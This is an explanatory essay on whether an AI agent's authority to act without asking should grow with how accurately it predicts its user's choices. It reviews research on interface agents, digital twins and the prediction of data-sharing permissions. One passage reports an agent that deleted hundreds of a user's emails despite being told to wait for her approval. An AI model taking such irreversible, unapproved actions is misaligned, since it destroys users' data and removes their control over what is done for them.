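# Should an Agent's Delegated Authority Scale with How Well It Predicts Its Principal?

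## The proposal and the ideas behind it

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that carries out tasks for someone as well as answering questions. Ruth, a hypothetical user, has an agent that manages her email, purchases and files. It drafts her replies, reorders household supplies and deletes old downloads. In the first week it asks her about nearly everything. After a few months of her answers, it can usually predict what she will say, and its questions start to seem like a waste of her time.

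One proposal for such agents would tie permission to that record. The more often the assistant predicts Ruth's decisions correctly, the more it may do without asking her. The proposal is appealing because every question interrupts her, and people who must approve a long run of requests tend to stop reading them.

Ruth is the *principal*, the person the agent acts for (the "user", where the agent is a product). The assistant's *delegated authority* is the set of actions it may take without asking her first. In the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)*, participants sorted actions into those an assistant should do automatically, those it should ask about and those it should never do. The actions included paying a small fee needed to finish an errand, reading private messages to fill in some details, and permanently deleting an old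 record without being asked to. Someone could allow the fee and forbid the deletion. So "more authority" means more kinds of action on the automatic list, but two lists of the same length can differ greatly in how much damage the actions on them could do.

### The first version: two thresholds

The idea is much older than language models. In the early 1990s, Robyn Kozierok and Pattie Maes at the MIT Media Laboratory built programs that learned to manage a person's calendar by watching that person do it. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) models the program on a personal secretary and contains more or less the whole proposal. At first the user does most of the scheduling. As the agent's suggestions match the user's own decisions more often, the user comes to trust it and hands over more of the work.

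The agent stored each situation together with what the user did in it. It described each meeting invitation using thirty-two features, covering the meeting itself, any conflicting meetings and the user's schedule that week. When a new invitation arrived, the agent found the five most similar stored cases and predicted the action they best supported, with closer matches counting for more. It also learned from the user's past actions how to judge similarity, giving more weight to features whose values had correlated with particular actions.

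Each prediction came with a confidence level:

confidence = (1 − (d_same / n_same) ÷ (d_other / n_other)) × n / N

Here d_same is the distance to the nearest stored case in which the user took the predicted action, and n_same is the number of close cases with that action. d_other and n_other are the same quantities for cases with a different action (n_other is set to 1 if there are none). N is the number of cases consulted (five), and n is the number of those within a fixed distance. A negative result counts as zero.

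Suppose all five cases are close, and the user accepted in four of them, the nearest at distance 2, and declined in one, at distance 4. Confidence in "accept" is then (1 − 0.5/4) × 5/5, or about 0.88. If only two of the five are close, one acceptance and one refusal at those same distances, confidence drops to (1 − 2/4) × 2/5, or 0.2. The agent is less confident when the precedents conflict or when it has few of them.

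Later systems kept the way the agent used this number. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two confidence thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the predicted action. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it performed the action without asking and could list it in a report to the user afterwards. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and could require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. Kozierok and Maes also imagined a user who let the agent act alone only on meetings that were still some way off. So even in the original version, whether the agent acted alone depended on its confidence and on limits the user set, which could vary with the stakes.

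The evidence was thin but encouraging. Seven agents worked through several months of invented meetings for simulated users. They made fewer wrong predictions over time, and their confidence rose for most of the right predictions while staying low for almost all of the wrong ones, so a confidence threshold could largely separate the two. Maes and Kozierok expected the inconsistencies of real people to slow the agents down, and they were only starting to test with real users when they published.

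They also favored going slowly because an agent that improves gradually gives its user time to learn how it makes decisions. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," Maes told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview now in Elon University's collection of predictions. But users can feel this trust without good grounds. Maes made roughly that complaint decades later, when she spoke to Rogers in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* She was still optimistic about agents, but she thought their engineers were neglecting the human side of the design and that people were trusting AI answers when they shouldn't.

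### What exactly is the agent predicting?

The calendar agent predicted the user's next action. An agent could try to predict other things too, which matters because it may be very good at predicting one and poor at predicting another.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separated several goals that people run together when they ask for AI that does what they want. An agent could follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Three of these correspond closely to things Ruth's assistant might predict:

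- *Predicted choice*: what Ruth would in fact choose, or approve, if the assistant asked her now.
- *Informed endorsement*: what she would approve with the relevant facts and time to think.
- Her good: what is best for her, whether or not she would ever agree. The table of Gabriel's goals in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) adds the words "objectively speaking".

Suppose Ruth smokes and her monthly cigarette order is due, but the shop has raised its price by 40% since last month. If the assistant shows her the reorder button, she will press it, as she always does. If it points out the new price and she thinks it over for ten minutes, she will buy the same cigarettes from a cheaper shop. It would presumably be better for her to buy none. The three targets lead to three different actions, even for a routine purchase.

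Of the three, only predicted choice can be checked against a ready answer, which Ruth gives every time she presses a button. To check a guess about her informed endorsement, someone would have to go through the facts with her, which would take more of her time than the question the assistant was trying to avoid. There may be no way to check a guess about her good, since Ruth, her doctor and her brother could disagree about it indefinitely. So when a developer reports that an agent predicts its user with 90% accuracy, the figure almost certainly refers to predicted choice, and an assistant that is right about the reorder button every month can still buy from the wrong shop.

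How much the difference between the three targets matters depends on the decision. They nearly always agree on tasks like archiving a newsletter, which make up much of an assistant's work. Predicted choice is also defensible on principle, because it is at least recognisably Ruth's own. An assistant that acts on her informed endorsement overrides what she would actually say, based on an untested guess. One that acts for her good might quietly fail to order the cigarettes, and she would be right to get rid of it.

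### From accuracy to permission

The argument for the proposal has three steps, and each depends on an assumption. First, the assistant has predicted Ruth's past decisions accurately, so it has learned what she wants. Second, because it has learned what she wants, it will act rightly on new decisions. Third, because it will act rightly, it has less need to ask.

Moving from accuracy to knowledge assumes that the assistant's score came from information about Ruth. Suppose it got 95 of her last 100 answers right. If she says yes to 95 requests in 100, a program that always predicts "yes" gets the same score from the *base rate*, how often an answer occurs anyway, and has learned nothing about her in particular. The step also assumes that her answers express what she wants, and the cigarette order shows that they can fail to. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the ways in which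 preferences inferred from behaviour go wrong. They may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adaptive, meaning that people have adjusted them to fit their circumstances. A person may also click on a link without benefiting from it.

Using an agent's past accuracy to justify trusting it with new decisions assumes that these resemble the old ones. Maes and Kozierok acknowledged that their agents could learn only where the user's behaviour was repetitive, and the agents discarded their oldest examples partly because habits change. It also matters which decisions the agent gets wrong. Five errors in a hundred could be five misfiled newsletters, or four misfiled newsletters and the misfiling of Ruth's tax records.

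An agent's good record can also fail to carry over to a new setting for reasons unrelated to predicting the person's wishes. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent access to her real inbox after it had worked well for weeks on a small test one. She had told it to suggest deletions and do nothing until she agreed, but it deleted hundreds of emails, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounted. In an explanation that Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue said the real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's working history to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent had therefore lost an explicit instruction rather than misjudged what she wanted. Yue said the weeks of success had made her overconfident, and a high score for predicting her choices could easily have had the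 same effect.

The last step, from acting rightly to asking less, assumes that the only purpose of a question is to find out the answer. But Ruth's "yes" also gives permission, which a correct prediction of it does not. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* that "a preference does not imply authorization". A person's dislike of cold sales pitches, for example, does not authorize an assistant to turn them down.

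They tested whether agents respect the difference between a preference and a permission. In each pair of simulated conversation histories, the assistant offers to do something regularly, such as declining sales pitches. The user accepts in one history and moves on without answering in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask in the second. An agent using a memory system called LangMem scored 0.75 on an existing test of tracking users' changing preferences, but it handled both histories in a pair correctly only 23% of the time. When the experimenters gave an agent with another memory system the content of the assistant's past offers, without noting whether the user had accepted them, the share of ignored offers it carried out rose from 26% to 53%. These agents ran on small, cheap models, and the best models may make these mistakes much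 less often, but the distinction doesn't depend on the error rates.

People also seem to care about how far an agent goes. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that prepare material, agents that suggest a step and agents that execute it. In its study of 30 people, who responded to scenarios, trust fell sharply after an agent misjudged just once how far it should go, even though the work itself was correct. Returning to the right behaviour did not necessarily restore trust. The study is small, but it suggests that people want more from an assistant than a correct outcome.

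A defender of the proposal can reply that Ruth can give permission in advance. She might say, "Once you're getting my household orders right 98% of the time, just place them." She consents by setting this rule, and accuracy only determines when it takes effect. Maes and Kozierok's users did much the same when they set their own thresholds. This version survives the objection about permission, but it is a more modest proposal, because a high score gives an agent no authority unless someone has given it such a rule.

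### Five roles for the user

Ruth could decide how much authority to grant using the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by what is left for the user to do.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | Helps on demand; may suggest actions but takes none without approval | Plans and directs the work |
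| 2. Collaborator | Does its share of a joint plan | Edits the plan and takes over any part at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and works over long stretches, and consults the user on preferences and direction | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| 4. Approver | Proceeds alone until it meets an obstacle, a missing password or a consequential action | Says beforehand which actions need approval; approves or rejects them |
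| 5. Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity log; presses an emergency off-switch |

Suppose Ruth's kettle breaks. As an operator, she shops for a new one and the assistant suggests search terms. As a collaborator, she reads reviews while the assistant compares prices. As a consultant, she tells the assistant what she cares about in a kettle, and it searches for one. As an approver, she sees the kettle it has picked and confirms the payment. As an observer, she leaves the assistant to choose and buy the kettle, which is delivered to her door.

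Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. Their main claim is that developers can decide this separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended if its job is narrow, such as doing calculations in the background all day. There can be good reasons to keep a capable agent low on the scale, such as when the user is trying to learn the skill or when someone has to answer for each decision. The scale has stayed in use. *Defining AI Agents (2026)*, a compendium of such measures, lists it with others that grade autonomy by the agent's task performance or role.

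If the claim is right, a better prediction score doesn't move Ruth's assistant along the scale until somebody decides that it should. The proposal is one rule for making that decision, and it needs its own argument because it doesn't follow from the assistant's improvement.

Feng and colleagues still let capability affect an agent's level. To measure the level, they suggest running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding more user involvement each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's level is the one at which it passes, so greater capability alone is enough to raise it. They also suggest that an outside body certify the *maximum* level at which an agent may operate, which fits the claim better.

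The scale also describes a whole agent, or at least a whole task, while people delegate in smaller pieces. Oh and colleagues give the example of a programmer who lets an agent edit test code freely but reviews every change to the application. Ruth might be an observer for newsletters, an approver for purchases and an operator for anything that deletes files. Her assistant's average accuracy across all three would mostly reflect newsletters, because there are so many of them, and would be a poor guide to whether the assistant should delete anything.

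## How accurately models predict one person's answers and choices

Much of the evidence on how well models predict a particular person comes from survey research. Social scientists would like to test questionnaires and experiments on simulated people before they pay real ones, so they have measured how closely a simulation's predicted choices match those of the person it is meant to represent.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults. Each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script about their life, work, health, money and politics and added its own follow-up questions. They then filled in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running questionnaire on Americans' lives and opinions, took a personality test and played five economic games for money.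 Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model some of this material and asked it how the person had answered a few GSS questions, whose answers they withheld. One version had only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Others had the interview, the person's remaining survey answers, or both. The researchers also threw out 27 questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview script, which left 150. The first version of the study used GPT-4o. The latest uses Claude Opus 5.5, and its main results are these:

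| Prediction | GSS answers matched | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 35% | |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 5% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Smaller model with the same material, fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 79% |
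| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

### Two benchmarks

A score of 72.8% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Random guessing is too easy to beat, because most people give the same answer to many of the questions. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone is right 59.3% of the time. A model given a person's demographics barely improves on this base rate.

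At the other end, 100% is too much to expect. People misread questions, answer carelessly when they have no firm view, and change their minds. *Test-retest agreement*, how often people give the same answer when asked again later, was 79.5% after two weeks. The last column of the table places each score between the two benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (score − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

For the model given the interview and survey answers, this fraction is 13.5/20.2, or about two-thirds. Researchers sometimes divide the score by the retest figure instead, which gives a higher result of 92%. But always giving the most common answer scores 75% on that measure, so most of the 92% can be reached without knowing anything about the individual.

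Retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy, though. Suppose Ruth wavers on some question and says "yes" nine times in ten, at random. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. So a model that only equals Ruth's retest agreement may still have a good deal of room to improve.

Park and colleagues tested whether the model used what it had about each person by comparing each simulation with one that had no personal information. The simulation based on demographics agreed with this generic one 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. The simulation based on interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, so the better scores do reflect information about individuals.

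The interviews contained the answer to about 10% of the questions and gave a basis for inferring it for another 30%. For example, the model can guess that someone who mentions being a full-time student has no supervisor at work. The interviews contained or implied the answer to about 70% of the questions about facts and behavior, but only about 25% of those about political and moral attitudes.

When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a small part of each transcript provided most of the gains. An assistant might likewise learn most of what it can from one kind of information early on, and improve little from months more of it.

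### Games with real money

The games are the part of the study most relevant to delegation, because the participants' choices had consequences. Participants knew that one game, chosen at random, would determine a bonus of up to $10. In one game, a participant divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In another, four people each received $4 and decided how much of it to put into a common pot, which the researchers would double and share equally. Participants also played a prisoner's dilemma and both roles in a game in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return.

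The researchers put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the predicted and actual choice. Random guessing was off by 0.39, and predicting the sample mean for everyone was off by 0.28. The model was off by 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and by 0.27 with demographics alone. The differences among the simulations were not statistically significant, so two hours of interview and a long questionnaire did not measurably help. No prompted simulation did meaningfully better than the sample mean. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

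The sample mean is an undemanding baseline, because the median gives the smallest average distance when the same guess is used for everyone. The fine-tuned models reached 0.24 to 0.25 by predicting almost the same choice for nearly everybody, which would be no use to an assistant acting for Ruth in particular.

The richer material did help the model tell who would give more and who would give less within each game, but it raised the correlation between predicted and actual giving only from 0.04 to 0.11 (zero means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People's choices in the two sessions correlated at 0.44, so the choices were noisy but contained a stable pattern that the model mostly missed.

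A better model did not solve the problem either. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the interview simulation's accuracy on the GSS from 65.6% to 69.4%, but its average error on the games barely changed, from 0.284 to 0.285.

One likely reason is that the interviews contained very little about this kind of choice. No interviewee said how they would play, and Claude found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

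The other reason is *hyper-rationality*, meaning that simulated people choose more like the self-interested players in economics textbooks than real people do. In the game with the common pot, a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so they earn the most by contributing nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns $2 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Real people often cooperate anyway. The simulations' choices were closer to the highest-earning ones than the participants' choices were, and adding the interviews and surveys did not correct this. Fine-tuning overcorrected and made the simulated people too generous.

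These games are artificial and probably unlike the decisions an email assistant would face. Still, they are a rare case in which researchers had a great deal of information about each person and then watched that person make a choice with something at stake. Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, which if anything makes their negative result more credible.

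### New questions for the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results than the GSS study. A *digital twin* is a language model with a detailed profile of one person in its prompt. The profiles came from a panel of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers then ran 19 new studies on both the panel members and their twins. In total, 1,784 people took part, and the studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

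The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one-sixth of the range and accuracy is 0.833. Twins with the full profile scored 0.748 on average, which was not significantly better than the 0.746 scored by twins with only 14 demographic facts. The model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

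It did help with telling people apart. The average correlation between people's answers and those of their twins was 0.20, against 0.145 with demographics alone. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving because it measures only whether the model ranks people correctly. Suppose Ruth would spend $40 on a kettle and her brother would spend $20. A model that predicts $30 for both and a model that predicts $50 for Ruth and $30 for her brother are both off by $10 each time, but only the second correctly predicts that Ruth would spend more. That would be useful to a market researcher, but an agent that relied on it to buy Ruth a kettle would spend $10 too much.

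The twins in the main analysis used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no setup got the average correlation above 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles, together with other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people's answers. This suggests the profiles contained only limited information about these choices, which would limit how much a more capable language model could improve the predictions.

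The simulations did much better on the GSS. On its questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.64 for their best prompted version. They used a different statistic and a newer model, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. The most likely explanation is that the GSS questions were close to the material in the prompt, which included the person's other answers to the same survey. The new studies were further from the material in the twins' profiles, and the games were further from what people had discussed in their interviews. In both cases, a lot of general information about a person was a poor substitute for information about how they make that kind of decision.

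The twins also answered factual questions more accurately than their human counterparts and more often picked the answer that a textbook would recommend. Sometimes they instead reproduced the errors that textbooks attribute to people. For example, people tend to stay with whichever option is preselected, and organ donation is a famous example. The twins showed this tendency strongly for organ donation but not at all in a new scenario about green energy, while the real participants showed the reverse pattern.

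Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found more striking cases using the same panel. In one task, people saw an arbitrary number and then estimated how many countries there are in Africa. Such numbers normally pull people's estimates toward them, but twins built on three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 92% of the time. In another task, about 45% of people typically refuse a hypothetical vaccine because harm caused by acting seems worse to them than harm caused by doing nothing. Twins built on five different models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Most models reproduced between five and seven of 16 such effects, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

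If Ruth is among the refusers, an assistant that accepted the vaccine for her would make a *false grant*, allowing an action on her behalf that she would have refused. Accepting might be closer than her own answer to what she would endorse if she were well informed, but the assistant would still have predicted her answer wrongly. Such an error is easy to miss because the action looks sensible.

### Predicting which actions a user wants

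An assistant mostly needs to predict which of its proposed actions the user will accept, which is a narrower task than predicting the user's opinions. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 19 computer science researchers who used a "deep research" agent, which searches the scientific literature and writes a long report. For each query, the agent proposed several actions, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining concepts with analogies, and the researchers ticked the ones they wanted. They made 8,103 of these choices over five weeks.

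The researchers then tested whether language models could predict the ticks. Users accepted 68% of the actions in the test set, so the researchers used macro-F1 to keep this base rate from inflating the results. F1 combines the share of predicted yeses that were correct with the share of actual yeses that the model found. Macro-F1 calculates this separately for yeses and noes and averages the two. Always predicting "yes" scores 0.81 for the yeses and 0 for the noes, or about 0.40 overall. Random guessing scored 0.497.

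GPT-5 scored 0.614 when its prompt contained examples of choices by all the users, and 0.683 when it contained only the past choices of the user in question. The gain came from the content of that user's choices, since the model scored 0.600 with an equal number of examples from all users and 0.592 when told how often the user accepted actions.

Users' past choices were the best guide, and other kinds of personal information were less useful. Adding research papers that the user had picked to represent their interests lowered the score to 0.582. Users also wrote five rules describing their ideal system. Predictions from those rules scored 0.603, below the 0.631 that GPT-5 achieved with five rules it had inferred from each user's past choices.

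This favors the proposal, since Ruth's assistant accumulates just such a log of accepted and rejected actions. Such a log also slightly improved the agent's suggestions. In a follow-up, users accepted 86% of the actions a model generated from their past choices, compared with 82% of those it generated from the query alone.

Five months after the original study, 18 of the users went through four of their old queries again. Their new choices matched their old ones with a macro-F1 of 0.672. GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same queries. A supporter of the proposal could argue that there is little point in asking people if the model predicts their choices about as well as their own later choices do.

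One problem with this argument is that the averages hide different kinds of error. Some users were very consistent, with one scoring 0.945, but GPT-5 predicted them less accurately than their consistency would allow. Others often changed their minds, with one scoring only 0.434. These changes weren't just random. One user first wanted a report to begin with definitions of fall detection because they suited its audience. The second time, the user was thinking of reading the report alone and didn't need to be told what a fall was. Asking the user could have revealed which purpose they had in mind this time, which their past choices could not show.

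The comparison also favors the model. An assistant has to predict what Ruth would say now, and her answer from five months ago may be a poor guide to that, whereas asking her gives the answer directly.

### From answers to decisions

Nearly all these studies measured what people said they thought, wanted or would do, in settings where a wrong answer had little or no consequence for them. Even the games involved only a few dollars. Researchers have also tried to predict data-sharing permissions and patients' treatment wishes, which are closer to the decisions someone might delegate. But a questionnaire leaves out much of an agent's job, because its designer has already identified the question and written the possible answers. Ruth's assistant has to recognize that a message from her bank calls for a decision, work out the options, and judge whether something about today makes her usual choice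 wrong.

The scores also weight every error equally, regardless of how much harm it would do. In the deep research study, acting on a wrongly predicted "yes" would have added an unwanted section to a report. The same error rate could do much more serious harm in an assistant that could send money.

Ruth's assistant has an advantage over a simulation built from interviews because it can observe what she does. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behavior to their simulations, and they cite earlier work in which a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use accurately predicted that person's later behavior. Past choices were also useful in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, which also suggests that observing behavior helps.

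But her behavior leaves little evidence about decisions she rarely makes, such as closing a bank account or lending money to a friend, so the assistant will have to extrapolate from other kinds of decisions. The twins in the study by Peng and colleagues had to do much the same, and more than 500 answers about a person predicted what that person would say barely better than 14 demographic facts did.

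## Predicting whether a user would approve, and knowing when the prediction is unsure

Suppose Ruth's assistant predicts 90% of her decisions correctly. The assistant is much more useful if its confidence is low on the other 10%, because it can ask her about those cases and handle the rest. If it is equally confident about everything, it can't tell which cases to ask about, so asking her less often means making more mistakes. An agent that sometimes acts without asking therefore needs good confidence estimates as well as good predictions.

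### Calibration, the Brier score and coverage

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that prove right. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

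The *Brier score* measures the error in the probabilities themselves:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Here the probability is the predicted chance that Ruth approves, and the outcome is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. A lower score is better, and a predictor that says 50% every time scores 0.25. Squaring the error makes confident mistakes raise the score disproportionately. Predicting a 90% chance of approval for something Ruth refuses adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, compared with 0.36 for a 60% prediction.

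*Coverage* is the share of decisions a predictor is confident enough to make without asking. A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage and leaves more questions for Ruth.

The table compares four imaginary predictors on the same ten requests. Ruth would approve seven of them and refuse three. If a predictor is at least 90% confident, it decides without asking her.

| Predictor | Predicted chance that Ruth approves | Correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Brier score | Decided without asking |
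| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always certain | 100% or 0% | 9 of 10 | 10 points | 0.10 | 10, with 1 mistake |
| Always doubtful | 55% or 45% | 9 of 10 | 35 points | 0.21 | None |
| Base rate | 70% every time | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.21 | None |
| Selective | 100% for six requests, 0% for two, 50% for two | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 8, with no mistakes |

The "always certain" and "always doubtful" predictors are accurate but badly calibrated. An assistant using the "always certain" predictor would act on its mistake with full confidence, while one using the "always doubtful" predictor would ask Ruth about everything, even though the predictions are nearly always right. The base-rate predictor is perfectly calibrated but no help, because it gives every request the same probability. The selective predictor is no more accurate than the first two, but it is the only one that Ruth could leave to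 handle most of the requests without a mistake. An assistant needs confidence that, like the selective predictor's, is calibrated and varies between requests.

### Predicting permission to share data

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a person would let an agent share a particular piece of their data, which is close to what Ruth's assistant would need to know. They asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants read requests, such as retrieving last year's tax filing, and decided whether the assistant could share each item it proposed to use, such as their Social Security number. They could answer "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never share".

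*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions user by user, including this one. Many have users write rules, and five guess the rules from the task at hand, but the paper describes only this one as predicting from the user's own past decisions.

The predictor has two parts. One is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which outputs a prediction of the new decision and a confidence level. Its prompt contains the person's past decisions and a short description of the person, including their age, use of AI and concern about privacy. The other part uses *collaborative filtering*, a method common in product recommendations, which finds people with similar past choices and predicts from what they chose. When this part's confidence is high, its predictions go into the language model's prompt as extra examples.

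The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions by 181 people, of which 5,244 were approvals and 2,319 were refusals. Always answering "allow" would therefore be right 69.3% of the time. The combined predictor was right 85.1% of the time, slightly more than the language model alone (84.4%) or collaborative filtering alone (83.3%).

The combined predictor wrongly approved 15.2% of the items users refused, about 350 false grants or roughly two per person. It also wrongly refused 14.8% of the items they approved, or about 780. Always answering "allow" would have shared all 2,319 refused items, so the predictor avoided about 85% of those false grants. That is a large improvement, but whether two false grants per person are tolerable depends on what they reveal, such as a hobby or a passport scan.

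Wu and colleagues then counted only the predictions made with a stated confidence of at least 0.91. Accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these predictions covered only 25.9% of the decisions. The predictor would handle about 1,960 decisions, getting about 110 wrong, and the user would have to make the other 5,600. The overall figures imply that the predictor was right about 82% of the time on the decisions left to the user, so its confidence did help separate easy decisions from hard ones.

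An assistant like this would decide about one question in four without asking Ruth, and would get roughly one in eighteen of those decisions wrong. The 94.4% may slightly overstate the predictor's skill, because the confident cases are probably the easy ones. If people approved nearly all of those items, always answering "allow" would also score well above 69.3% on them.

Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better on its most confident predictions, with 95.8% accuracy at 27.3% coverage. The language model alone reached 89.9% at 18.8% coverage. So the choices of similar people were a better guide to which predictions to trust than the language model's stated confidence.

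### Some people are much easier to predict

The predictor was right every time for 12.7% of users. For the fifth of users it predicted worst, its accuracy averaged 69.7%, about what always answering "allow" achieves across all users. For 37% of users, it approved nothing they had refused, but for about half of all users, it approved more than a tenth of the items they had refused.

The hardest users to predict tended to be those whose choices varied between areas of life. One was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home but not about money, shopping or social life. The predictor seems to have applied this person's habits in one group of areas to the other, and its accuracy for them was 49%. Self-reported trust in AI and concern for privacy did not differ significantly between the best- and worst-predicted fifths of users, so a questionnaire at setup might not reveal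 whether Ruth would be easy or hard to predict.

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's agreement with users varied even more widely from person to person. The study asked 307 people in the US and UK whether various phone apps could use things such as their location, camera and contacts, and collected 14,682 decisions. Each person also wrote a short statement of their attitude to sharing information. With this statement in its prompt, GPT-4o agreed with 70% of the decisions overall, but its agreement with individual users ranged from 22% to 100%.

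The statements raised average agreement by only four points, but the effect on individuals ranged from a gain of 55 points to a loss of 33. Those who gained most had often written something emphatic and then acted on it, such as granting every permission an app requests. Some of those whose agreement fell had been equally emphatic and then done the opposite.

*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) found a similar gap between attitudes and choices. It tested newer models on 1,000 people from five studies of data sharing, including 200 of Wu and colleagues' participants. The models received descriptions of each person but none of their past decisions. People's experience with AI often predicted their choices better than their attitudes to privacy did. The people with the most AI experience were the hardest to predict, possibly because the models assumed that these people would share freely.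 This is a problem for the proposal, since experienced users are presumably among the most likely to give an agent substantial work.

### What a few examples add

With no past decisions in its prompt, Wu and colleagues' predictor was right 66.9% of the time, which is worse than always answering "allow". Past decisions on just one to four requests, each of which could involve several items of data, raised this to 77.7%. Further examples helped less, but they kept reducing the false grants:

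| Past requests available per user | Refused items wrongly shared | Approved items wrongly withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The first few examples mostly taught the predictor what people were willing to share. It was slower to learn what they wanted to withhold, perhaps because the data contained fewer than half as many refusals as approvals. Ruth could therefore notice her assistant becoming much less restrictive in its first week, even though its rate of false grants had barely improved.

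Examples don't always raise accuracy. When Groschupp and colleagues added eight past decisions to a prompt that already contained the user's statement, agreement fell by about one point. The model became more cautious, wrongly allowing fewer requests and wrongly refusing more.

### Sensitive data divides people most

Wu and colleagues' participants disagreed most about account credentials, employment details, driver's license numbers, travel itineraries and passport documents. They disagreed nearly as much about bank details and Social Security numbers, but largely agreed about hobbies and the music they listened to.

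The choices of similar people are less informative where people disagree, and the predictor was less accurate there. It was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59% of the time about payment details, 62% about personal identification numbers and 64% about employment details.

Most of the mistakes on sensitive data were refusals. For instance, the predictor withheld 87.5% of the payment details that users were willing to share. An assistant that erred this way would be irritating more often than dangerous. But for employment details and travel history, it shared 28.6% of the items that users had refused to share. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the most divisive kinds of data out of the predictions. That would make the assistant safer, but Ruth would still have to answer most of the questions about the data that matters most to her.

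### The people who wanted to be asked

All of these accuracy figures leave out the hesitant answers. Wu and colleagues scored predictions only against "always share" and "never share" answers, because only those settled what the assistant should do in future. They also dropped participants who gave fewer than five such answers. On ordinary requests, participants chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11%, and in more than half of their answers they told the assistant to ask again next time.

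This makes sense for training a predictor, but it changes what the 85.1% means. A working assistant would also encounter requests that people hesitate over, which are probably harder to predict. Even if it correctly predicted that Ruth would approve one of them, it would still have to ask, because she has told it to.

Flemings and Annavaram kept all four answers. Given descriptions of each person's attitudes and experience, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right one 42.7% of the time on the sample from Wu and colleagues' study. Predicting the most common answer to each question would have been right 54% of the time. The comparison slightly favors this baseline, because Gemini was not given anyone else's answers.

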